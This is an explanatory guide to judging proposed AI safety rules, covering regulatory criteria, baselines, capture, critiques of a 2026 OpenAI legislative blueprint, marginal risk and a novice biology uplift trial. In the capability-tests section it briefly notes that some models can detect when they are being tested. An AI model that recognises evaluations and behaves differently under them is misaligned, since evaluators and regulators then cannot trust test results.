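# How to judge a proposed AI safety regulation on its merits

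## Background: what AI safety rules do and what makes a rule good

AI safety regulation is law meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Older law on privacy, discrimination and product liability already covers many uses of AI. Much of the newer legislation is narrower and targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. Legislators usually identify a frontier model by a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which the rule applies. Their main worry is catastrophic risk, the chance of very large harm from one incident. Several US legislative texts set the minimum at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

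### The main kinds of rule

Most proposals use one or more of six kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | What it demands | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish specified facts, or give them to the government: a safety plan, say, or test results | The developer |
| Incident reporting | Tell an authority about accidents, misuse or security breaches within a fixed time | The developer, and sometimes companies that deploy the model |
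| Audit | Let an outsider examine the safety measures and report on them | The developer, and the auditor, which may be an independent verification organization (a licensed private body that assesses whether a developer's safety measures are adequate) |
| Licensing before release | Get official permission before putting a model on the market | The developer |
| Emergency suspension | Stop training a model, or withdraw it, when an authority so orders | The developer or operator of the system named in the order |
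| Outright ban | Refrain from building or using a class of systems | Everyone in the jurisdiction |

The kinds of AI safety rules differ most in what happens to a model before the agency reaches a decision. Licensing keeps the model off the market until the agency approves it, while a suspension power leaves it on the market unless the agency orders it off. Disclosure and reporting rules leave the release decision to the developer, and any effect they have comes from giving other people enough information to object, sue or regulate further.

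A rule's type doesn't reliably show how burdensome it is, though. *Rules for Robots*, a framework for judging AI regulation from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, ranks disclosure as more flexible than rules about what a system may contain, but says disclosure becomes burdensome when it brings intrusive audits or exposes trade secrets. A single law can also combine different types of rule. New York City's law on automated hiring, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to tell job seekers that software will assess them and to have independent auditors test that software for bias every year. Two rules of the same type can also differ in what they specify. A safety standard for driverless cars might require a certain accuracy in recognizing pedestrians or a particular sensor. The institute prefers the accuracy standard because it helps to keep the law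 from favoring particular technologies or firms.

### Judging a text against a baseline

Judging a rule on its merits means reading what its text requires and estimating what would follow. That estimate should be compared with a baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Many arguments about AI rules leave out the baseline.

In July 2023 several leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release. Suppose a country with ten frontier developers makes such testing mandatory, and seven of them would have kept testing anyway (these numbers are invented). The law adds testing at the other three, makes the seven less likely to stop, and may make their tests more rigorous. Neither supporters nor opponents should attribute the benefits or costs of testing at all ten companies to the law.

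A baseline is also a forecast, so it is harder to establish than a description of current conditions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says analysts must consider "no action" as one of the options, and wants them to project whether the problem would grow, hold steady or resolve itself. The projection should also account for other laws. If several states already require incident reports, the benefit of a federal reporting rule is only what it adds to theirs, and a federal rule that displaced stricter state laws could leave people less protected than they would be without it.

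*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly an AI policy emphasizes each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A legislator facing hundreds of bills could use these scores to sort them. But the team says the scores do not measure effectiveness or desirability, so a high safety score does not show that a bill would make anyone safer.

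Debate over a rule tends to mix three questions that can have different answers: whether the risk is real, whether the rule is a good response to it, and whether the people promoting it are sincere. After a gunman killed sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, Parliament tightened gun control. The danger and the grief behind the measures were plain. Yet *Principles of Good Regulation*, a 2003 leaflet by the Better Regulation Task Force, the independent body that advised the British government on regulation, used the measures to illustrate the hazards of a knee-jerk reaction and judged them largely ineffective against gun crime. The leaflet gives no figures, and the verdict depends on the goal, since reducing gun crime in general is different from preventing massacres with legally owned handguns. But neither the reality of the danger nor the sincerity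 of the legislators could settle whether the measures were a good response.

Even careful critics can easily slide from questions about risk to questions about motive. In discussing the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, the Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that there is little evidence linking more computing power to more risk. It then points out that Elon Musk signed the letter and went on to launch an AI company. His conduct may show how seriously he took the letter, but it has no bearing on whether computing power makes models dangerous. Motives do matter for spotting regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends the rules to serve itself at the public's expense, but judging a rule still requires reading its text.

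### Where the criteria come from

Governments had worked out what to ask of a new rule well before anyone proposed to regulate frontier models. In 1995 the OECD, an organization made up mostly of wealthy democracies, recommended a checklist of ten questions to its members. Officials had met two years earlier and compared 15 existing checklists from ten countries and the European Commission, so the list records what working regulators already broadly agreed on. The questions, in short form, are these:

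1. Is the problem correctly defined?
2. Is government action justified?
3. Is regulation the best form of action?
4. Is there a legal basis?
5. Which level of government should act?
6. Do the benefits justify the costs?
7. Is the distribution of effects across society transparent?
8. Is the rule clear and accessible to its users?
9. Have all interested parties had the chance to present their views?
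10. How will compliance be achieved?

The notes to the OECD's questions set stricter requirements than the questions suggest. To define a problem, regulators must give evidence of its size and explain why it arose, including the incentives of those who cause it. To justify action, they must assume a government of realistic competence, not a perfect one. The requirement on distribution is weaker. Regulators should show who gains and who loses, but the OECD does not ask whether the result is fair. The OECD also admitted that countries with such checklists had generally applied them badly, partly because officials disliked the discipline. The 2008 financial crisis gave it reason to return to the subject, and a later OECD recommendation on regulatory policy refers to the major regulatory failings that the crisis exposed.

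Britain arrived at a shorter list: regulation should be transparent, accountable, targeted, consistent and proportionate. According to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, the minister David Clark told the House of Commons that the new task force had published these principles on January 21, 1998. Parliament gave them statutory force in 2006. The 2003 leaflet turns each principle into instructions. For example, policymakers should consider doing nothing, and they should think about small firms first because these are least able to absorb the burden of complex rules. Regulators should explain their decisions and offer accessible appeals.

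The leaflet's examples of failure are at least as useful as its principles. A duty to recycle refrigerators left them piling up because the country had too little capacity to process them. A requirement to check the criminal records of all new teachers overwhelmed the bureau that ran the checks. Both rules had defensible aims, but the administration could not carry them out. A law that made every frontier model wait for a license would likewise depend on an agency with enough staff able to examine the models.

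Robert Baldwin, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, and the economist Martin Cave approached the matter from another side. They wanted to know when a regulator deserves public support, and proposed five tests:

- **Legislative mandate:** has an elected legislature authorized what the regulator is doing?
- **Accountability:** does the regulator answer to a democratic institution?
- **Due process:** are its procedures fair, open and accessible?
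- **Expertise:** does it have the specialist judgment that the task needs?
- **Efficiency:** does it achieve its purpose without wasting resources?

These tests suit an existing regulator better than a bill. A bill before Congress is itself the proposed mandate, so the useful question is whether its text would give the regulator a clear mandate.

Together, the three lists cover most of what is needed to judge an AI safety rule, though the match is loose in places.

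| Test | OECD checklist | British principles | Baldwin and Cave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the risk exists | Questions 1 and 2 | Proportionality | No direct match; expertise helps in weighing evidence |
| Effect of the rule on the risk | Questions 2, 3 and 10 | Targeting | Expertise, efficiency |
| Total costs and benefits | Question 6 | Proportionality | Efficiency |
| Distribution of costs and benefits | Question 7 | Proportionality, through its concern for small firms | No direct match |
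| Contestability | Questions 4 and 9 | Accountability, transparency | Accountability, due process, and mandate as the standard for review |

Contestability means that those affected by a decision can learn the reasons for it, respond to them and have someone independent review the decision. Under the OECD's ninth question, they should get a hearing while officials are still writing the rule. The British leaflet adds appeals once the rule is in effect, when an agency refuses a license or orders a suspension.

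Procedure matters even when a rule prevents disasters at low cost. Baldwin (2015), in *Regulatory Excellence and Lucidity*, argues that good results at low cost would be enough only if everyone agreed on what counts as a good result. Regulators' mandates are usually vague and disputed, so the people affected want a fair part in deciding what they mean. His main example is the UK's Environment Agency, which had a duty to further sustainable development. The government's 2002 guidance on what that meant was a cryptic list of ten policies whose legal force was unclear. A statute requiring an agency to keep AI "safe" would create much the same problem. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which shares few of Baldwin's assumptions, also urges Congress not to pass vague AI safety laws that leave the hard questions to regulators.

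In *Is Regulation Right?* (2000), Baldwin complained that there were at least ten British criteria, counting the pitfalls to avoid, that they conflicted with one another, and that nobody had told regulators how to trade one off against another. His example was the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which the task force had presented as a model of bad regulation. He argued that the trouble was partly the difficulty of the task. Pit bulls are a loosely defined type with no breed register, other dogs bite too, and the real danger may be the owner. A critic should therefore separate the difficulty of a problem from the skill of the people tackling it. Defining a dangerous AI model is difficult in a similar way. Compute is easy to measure, but a compute threshold selects models by size, while much of the harm depends on who uses them and for what.

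### An early framework for AI

*Rules for Robots* was an early attempt to apply this tradition to AI. In it, with the proposals of 2023 in mind, the Competitive Enterprise Institute condensed a 1993 executive order by President Clinton and the White House's 2003 guidance for regulatory analysis into four steps: demonstrate that a problem exists, define the desired outcome, list alternative solutions, and rank them.

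For the first step, the institute wants proof that the problem is systemic and a tested explanation of its cause. If a facial recognition system misidentifies people of one race more often than others, a rule requiring auditors to correct each mistake would not fix the cause, which may be unrepresentative training data. The second step includes choosing in advance the data that will show whether the rule is working. For the third, the institute lists nine ways to make driverless cars safer, from no action through voluntary guidelines and liability law to compulsory testing, and notes that a study comparing only versions of compulsory testing would have missed most of these options. The options can then be ranked by cost-benefit analysis, by the cost of reaching an agreed goal, or by comparing the risks a rule removes with the risks it creates.

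Most of this is sound whatever one's politics. The institute's free-market position shows in its defaults. It argues for a "presumption of liberty," puts the burden of proof on those who want preemptive regulation, and favors resilience, by which it means letting markets adapt and grow richer, over prevention. One of its arguments is that, across eight scenarios for advanced AI, resilience comes out ahead in four and prevention is never the clear winner. But counting scenarios ignores how likely each one is and how much damage it would bring, which are what matter in a decision about catastrophic risk. The institute does accept strict controls where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

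It offers little on two of the tests. It mentions that costs can fall hardest on small businesses but has no separate step for distribution, and it recommends public comment but has no test for appeals. Its reading of the evidence on AI risk is from 2023, so its findings are more out of date than its steps.

### The order of the tests

The five tests work best in the order of the table above, because failing an early one can make the later ones pointless. If there is no good evidence of a risk, the rule has nothing to reduce and its whole cost is wasted. If the risk is real but the rule would not reduce it, there are no benefits to weigh against the costs. Who pays and who gains can be judged once there is some estimate of the costs and benefits. Contestability comes last because it concerns the decisions officials will make under the rule, but it matters no less than the other tests. A failure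 here is also often the easiest to fix, since a committee can add a right of appeal by amendment.

Starting with evidence puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the rule, which is a choice of values. Carvão and colleagues argue that every framework for judging policy contains such choices and that analysts have a duty to make them explicit. The burden can vary by rule. A ban or a licensing scheme can keep useful products from people for years, so it should require strong evidence. An incident-reporting rule usually has far smaller downsides and produces some of the evidence that the first test requires, so a legislature can reasonably adopt one while the size of the risk is still disputed.

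## When the motives of a rule's advocates matter

None of the five tests depends on who supports a rule. Public arguments about AI regulation often start with that question, and many of them commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. Suppose a company that makes smoke alarms lobbies for a law requiring one in every rented home. The company wants to sell alarms, but that doesn't affect whether the law would save lives. That depends on how many tenants die in fires, how many homes already have alarms and whether people would replace the batteries.

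People can also commit the fallacy in a rule's favor if they forget the lesson of the Dunblane gun controls and treat sincere support as proof that a law is sound. Sincerity makes advocates somewhat less likely to lie but does very little to prevent mistakes. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, recommends trusting principled actors more than unprincipled ones but concedes that principled people may be mistaken.

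An advocate's motives matter when a legislator has to take the advocate's word for something. If the alarm company says its own trials showed a large fall in deaths, and nobody else has seen the trials, the legislator has good reason to doubt the claim, because the company has an interest in the result.

### How much a firm's support is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a way to work out how much doubt. Start from an even chance that a proposed AI rule is good, meaning that it would do more good than harm. A frontier developer then announces its support. To learn anything from the announcement, an analyst needs two estimates: how often this firm would back a good rule (g) and how often it would back a bad one (b). With an even starting chance, the formula is short:

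chance that the rule is good, given the firm's support = g ÷ (g + b)

The figures below are invented, but they cover three common situations.

| The firm's situation | Backs a good rule | Backs a bad rule | Chance the rule is good, given its support |
|---|---|---|---|
| It supports most rules for its industry | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| The rule would cost it money | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| It gains most from badly designed rules | 40% | 60% | 40% |

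In a set of 100 rules, half of them good, the firm in the first row backs 40 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones, so 40 of the 70 rules it supports are good, or 57%. The firm in the second row backs only 20 rules, but 15 of them are good, so its support is much stronger evidence that a rule is good. The firm in the third row backs 20 good rules and 30 bad ones, so its support should make people a little more skeptical of a rule.

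The same arithmetic applies to silence and complaints. The firm in the second row declines to back 35 of the good rules and 45 of the bad ones, so its refusal lowers the chance that a rule is good only slightly, from 50% to about 44%. People expect companies to resist rules that cost them money, so this resistance is weak evidence that a rule is bad.

Counting supporters is riskier. If ten firms like the one in the first row backed a rule, and each had decided independently, the chance that the rule is good would rise to about 95%. But ten firms with the same business model may all be responding to the same profit forecast, in which case their support provides little more evidence than one firm's would.

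Nobody has reliable figures for how often a given company backs good and bad rules, so the percentages will always be rough. Estimating them is still useful because it makes critics complete their argument. Someone who says that a rule must be bad because OpenAI supports it is placing OpenAI in the third row, and needs to explain why the company would prefer a bad rule to a good one.

These concerns about motive apply to claims we accept on an advocate's word. Suppose a developer says its model can help a novice break into a hospital's computer network, and a government laboratory repeats the test and gets the same result. The developer's motive is then no longer a reason to doubt the claim. It could still have influenced which tests the developer chose to publicize, so it still makes sense to ask what else the company tested.

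### Stigler's theory and the bootleggers

Economists have explained why a firm might prefer a bad rule. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation. His central claim was that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, though he allowed for exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

Stigler listed four things an industry can get from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is often less attractive than it looks because new firms enter the industry to claim a share, whereas barriers keep the gains with existing firms. This is how he explained the US quotas on imported oil. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to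 the industry. He thought voters would reject such quotas if they knew the facts and could vote on them directly, but voting on every such question would take far too much time and effort, so they leave the decisions to representatives.

Stigler's evidence on trucking is more mixed than his thesis. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, and railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul business. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing 48 states, Stigler found looser limits on four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the railroads' average haul was longer and trucks threatened them less, and where more of the highways had a high-quality surface. The first two factors are private interests,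 but the third is at least partly a public one, since heavy trucks damage weak roads. Together the three accounted for about half the variation between states. So the limits seem to have protected both railroads and roads, and knowing that the railroads lobbied for them would not show which effect was larger.

Other writers have since qualified the theory. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, says that Stigler "overclaims." Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a narrower point from the economist Sam Peltzman, that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large firms. His examples include the US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which established firms can afford far more easily than small ones.

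Bruce Yandle considered the advocates of regulation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He recalled joining a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, and he was more surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He named his explanation after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

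People often tell this story as a warning about coalitions, but it also helps an analyst decide what to investigate. The bootlegger profits only if people keep drinking on Sundays, so his support suggests that the law will move some of the drinking underground. That leaves the factual question of how much drinking would stop altogether. A law that greatly reduced Sunday drunkenness might be worth having even if it made a few smugglers rich.

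The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies both theories to AI. In its account, safety advocates are the Baptists, many of them sincere, and the large developers are the bootleggers. It argues that competition gives those developers a motive to support costly rules, which could slow down challengers. Technical leadership has moved among five or six companies, and the price of generative AI, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80% since 2023.

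This is a reasonable account of what incumbents might want, but the R Street Institute reaches its verdict "regardless of the actual magnitude" of the risks, and the value of a safety rule depends mostly on that magnitude. The institute prefers private governance through bodies such as insurers and voluntary standards organizations, which it expects competition to keep honest. But developers can try to influence private standard-setters too, so this alternative needs the same scrutiny.

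### What counts as capture

People often use "regulatory capture" to describe any rule that a large company likes. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it more carefully, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence brought about. Under this definition, a law that benefits the public is not capture even if companies persuaded Congress to pass it, and neither is a bad law that industry did nothing to bring about. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show both that the outcome is bad, which takes evidence about risks, effects and costs, and that industry influence caused it.

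The team interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. This is nearly the opposite of Stigler's main worry, though Wei and colleagues count both as forms of capture. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means steering attention toward some problems and away from others. In ten, experts mentioned influence through academic research. Most experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

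Seventeen interviews can show what informed people were worried about in early 2024, but not how common capture is. The experts also disagreed about the public interest, naming 14 goals for regulation. Someone who prioritizes innovation and someone who prioritizes preventing harm could disagree about whether the same law meets the first half of the definition.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around the EU's final negotiations on its AI Act and three international AI summits. The count is good evidence that the articles reported a lot of industry influence, but it does not measure how much worse any particular rule became as a result.

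There is reason to expect the problem to be serious in AI. According to the summary in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI and other high-tech industries are unusually open to capture because innovation is rapid, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. An agency may have to ask a developer how its model works before it can write a test, and the developer may have a newer model by the time the test is ready.

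Metcalf's three features should make a legislature more careful with any AI safety rule, but they apply to the whole industry, so the legislature cannot use them to tell a captured rule from a sound one. They also help companies that want weaker rules as much as companies that want barriers against rivals.

### The accusations of 2026

In 2026 critics made both kinds of accusation against OpenAI and Anthropic. One was that the companies were using safety to hold back competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* discussed their warnings about powerful Chinese models alongside the commercial threat from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are often cheaper, and a September report by Mozilla put the best of them just over four months behind the leading closed American models. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London,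 called the timing of the companies' appeals for a slower pace "very suspicious." Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel."

Von Thun said that many of the safety concerns were genuinely held, and Loke thought that the companies had both safety concerns and commercial worries. Both critics' complaint is about who should decide what counts as safe, and it would still apply if every executive were sincere.

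The other accusation was that the companies wanted rules too weak to restrain them. An opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), argued that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they design it. The column cited the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September, which called for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee but did not mention government oversight. The column also compared the companies with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who in 2022 asked Congress to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. According to the column, he chose that agency because it was short of money and its rival, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was not.

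A single clause can hardly be both too strict for challengers and too lax for its authors, but a long bill may contain clauses of both kinds. Arguing about motives cannot settle which clauses are too strict and which are too lax.

OpenAI's fullest answer is its blueprint for federal legislation, published on June 2, 2026, which Khan (2026) reprints with a commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI says there that no single lab or interest group should decide the pace of AI development, and that rules should concentrate on the gravest risks "without locking today's industry structure into law." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation like that for cars, aircraft and drugs. According to the Los Angeles Times column, his reason is that governments may act too late if they wait for the harm to appear, as they usually have with new technologies.

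These answers also come from interested parties, so they deserve the same scrutiny as the accusations. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block the release of models that fail safety tests, including Anthropic's own. That puts its support nearer to the second row of the table, unless its rivals would find the tests much harder to pass. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in October that he favored a "lighter touch." That fits badly with the theory that OpenAI wants heavy rules to crush small competitors, and better with the theory that it wants light rules for itself.

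Companies that oppose regulation have just as much money at stake. The accord's signatories also included Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, and the column argues that all of them gain when the government doesn't intervene. Nvidia sells the chips used to train frontier models, so a rule that slowed training would reduce its sales. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies tried to weaken Europe's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including statements by Altman and by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

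Critics of safety rules rightly say that OpenAI profits from some of them, but an investor in OpenAI's smaller rivals profits when a rule fails. An analyst who discounts what one says should also discount what the other says, and give extra weight to anyone who argues against their own interest. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, observed that even some challengers were asking governments to intervene. Their support is more informative than an incumbent's if the rules would cost them more.

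### Turning suspicion into checks on the text

Suspicion is most useful for deciding which parts of a bill to read closely. Four questions cover most of the places where a self-interested drafter could gain something.

1. Who drafted the clause? Compare the bill with companies' published proposals and note which wording survived.
2. Who is exempt? Thresholds, definitions and deadlines can exempt a company as effectively as a clause headed "exemptions."
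3. Who sets the standard? Many statutes leave the real content to a body that will write the tests later.
4. What liability does the bill remove? Include any state laws it would displace and any lawsuits it would prevent.

A troubling answer is a reason to work out what the clause would do in practice and whether different wording would serve the public better.

Khan's commentary, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is a good example of the method. She noted that most press coverage of OpenAI's blueprint had focused on why the company wrote it, and she asked instead what it would take to make the proposal work. The blueprint has three parts. Congress would adopt the common elements of frontier safety laws from California, New York and Illinois and then override state laws on the same risks. Congress would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation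 (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, and fund broader defenses, for example against cyberattacks and biological threats. The blueprint is a set of principles, and OpenAI expects others to settle the details, so a missing definition is not by itself a sign of bad faith, though it is something Congress still has to work out.

OpenAI wrote the whole blueprint, so its choices about where to be precise are informative. Khan finds that the blueprint specifies the override of state law far more fully than the tests and definitions that would replace state law. It never defines "severe risk," although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. She worries that Congress may adopt the plan as it stands because it looks finished and is presented as urgent. She recommends that policymakers build enough expertise to write their own.

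The blueprint would place the strictest duties on the most capable models, which should spare small companies, but it gives no threshold, so it is harder to see who would be exempt. A startup might escape the rules for years and then have to pay the full cost of audits and evaluations just as it became a serious competitor. Khan argues that nobody can tell whether the plan protects newcomers or incumbents until Congress decides on the threshold and who pays.

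The evaluation deadline would create another exemption. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The rule would therefore be weakest when CAISI had the most models to evaluate. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, or increasing funding as the number of models grows.

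The duty to report safety incidents depends on a developer being able to watch its model in use. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can no longer see what other people do with it, so the duty would largely miss open-weight models. This gap would help several of OpenAI's competitors, so it doesn't fit a simple story of self-dealing. It is still a defect, and someone looking only for provisions that favor OpenAI might have missed it.

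Khan thinks setting the standards gives the most leverage. CAISI would formally write the methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to speed up its own development, but it would write them with the developers and rely partly on data they supply. "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime," she writes. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' help, since much of the expertise exists only inside them. As safeguards, she proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

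There is a similar concern about the auditors, because developers would choose and pay them. Khan points out that governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too many assessments to handle. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the work, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. CAISI would still need to recruit people from the labs, so she wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period for staff who move between the two. The blueprint proposes recruiting from the labs but doesn't include those safeguards.

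The blueprint's position on liability is better than a cynic would expect. It rejects blanket safe harbors (legal protections from lawsuits) and says that companies should remain accountable for severe harms. But it doesn't specify how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or whether following the federal rules would be a complete defense, and each of those choices could matter more than the general promise. Khan also notes that tying accountability to the severity of the harm could leave people with no remedy for lesser but still significant injuries.

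Two other provisions would reduce companies' legal exposure without mentioning liability. If Congress overrode state law before CAISI's tests existed, California's law, which is already in force, would stop applying to these risks before a replacement was working. The blueprint also asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share safety information. Khan reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. There is precedent for letting companies exchange narrow technical warnings about cyberattacks. Sharing evaluation methods and lessons about when to release a model is more sensitive, because rivals could use the same meetings to agree on how fast to compete. She wants antitrust agencies to examine that risk and Congress to keep any permitted sharing narrow.

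## Evidence that the risk exists

A claim that an AI system is dangerous usually contains several smaller claims, and the evidence can be much stronger for some than for others. For a chatbot to help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, for example, the model must have the relevant knowledge, and the person must be able to get it out of the model and do the laboratory work. Someone must also deliberately try, and existing safeguards must fail. A bill's supporters may have excellent evidence that models know a lot of virology but none about what novices can do in a laboratory. Listing the claims separately shows which ones still need support.

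### What each kind of evidence can establish

A recorded incident proves that a kind of harm can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often the harm will happen, because estimating a rate also requires knowing how much people used the system. Ten accidents in a thousand uses is a far higher rate than ten in a billion. Incident records may also be incomplete, because companies learn of most incidents first and may keep them quiet.

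A few years without an AI catastrophe also do little to settle the argument over the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, five years without one would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only annual chances above about 45%, since a 45% yearly chance still produces five such years about one time in twenty. Hardly anyone claims that the risk is that high.

Controlled trials can isolate what an AI contributes. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without it, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. For dangerous subjects, though, volunteers have to practice on a harmless substitute, and developers have usually released newer models by the time the results appear. A trial can also miss a real effect if few people succeed in either group.

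Capability tests give questions or tasks to the model itself. They are cheap enough to repeat for every new release, so they are often the only evidence about the newest models. They measure what a model can do under the tester's conditions, not what a person could do with its help. A tester who prompts the model badly will underestimate its abilities, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

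When a harm has never happened and nobody can test for it safely, analysts turn to models of how it might unfold and to analogies with older technologies. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on AI rules, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence should include simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases as well as observed harms. They say the science of evaluating AI is too immature to insist on randomized trials, as medicine can. They use the history of consumer products and energy to argue for independent checks on companies' safety claims. Such analogies are better evidence about how companies behave than about what an AI model can do.

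Experts can make forecasts about any question, including questions that no test can answer, but the value of a forecast depends on whether anyone can check it. A forecaster who predicts next year's test results will soon have a score, which people can use to decide how far to trust the next prediction. But nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to use the score.

### Marginal risk

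Much of what AI systems can do for a criminal, a search engine or a textbook could do already. Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds beyond what people could already do without it. Unlike a rule's baseline, it concerns the AI system and not the law. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and its core is four steps:

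1. Name the threat: who would do what, and to whom?
2. Find out how people could carry it out without the AI.
3. Identify the defenses that already exist.
4. Estimate what the AI adds once those defenses have done their work.

In an invented example, criminals without AI send a hospital's staff 1,000 fraudulent emails a week. The hospital's filter stops 90% of them, and 2% of the remaining 100 fool someone, so two frauds succeed. With AI, the criminals send 5,000 emails a week, and the emails are more convincing. The filter still stops 90%, but 4% of the remaining 500 succeed, so there are 20 frauds and the marginal risk from AI is 18 a week. If the hospital then uses AI to improve its filter and stops 98%, only 100 emails arrive, four succeed, and the marginal risk falls to two. An analyst who left out the improved filter would attribute 18 frauds a week to the model, even though better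 defenses could prevent most of them.

Comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a growing risk. If each model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, the chance of success rises by 77% after six releases, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. A regulator should therefore compare a new model both with its predecessors and with a world without such models.

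Turning ratios into absolute numbers also helps, because doubling a risk of one in a million adds only one in a million. Whether that increase is worth a law depends on the size of the harm and the cost of the rule, which break-even analysis compares.

### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative public test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no relevant laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Apart from safety training, nobody taught either group how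 to use the laboratory or which materials to choose.

The tasks modeled reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

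Too few people succeeded for the trial to show that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the rest, a gap just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could hinder novices or more than double their success rate. The researchers added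 this analysis because the success rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

In a survey that accompanied the trial, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of participants would finish the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were too high, and the predicted gap did not appear. The trial's planners, however, overestimated how hard beginners would find it to grow cells. These errors are a reason to ask for a trial where one is possible, though one survey can't discredit expert judgment about AI.

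Tests on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Its headline figure of a 4.16-fold improvement appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy, better by watching than by reading. Beginners may also not notice when a model is wrong, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences.

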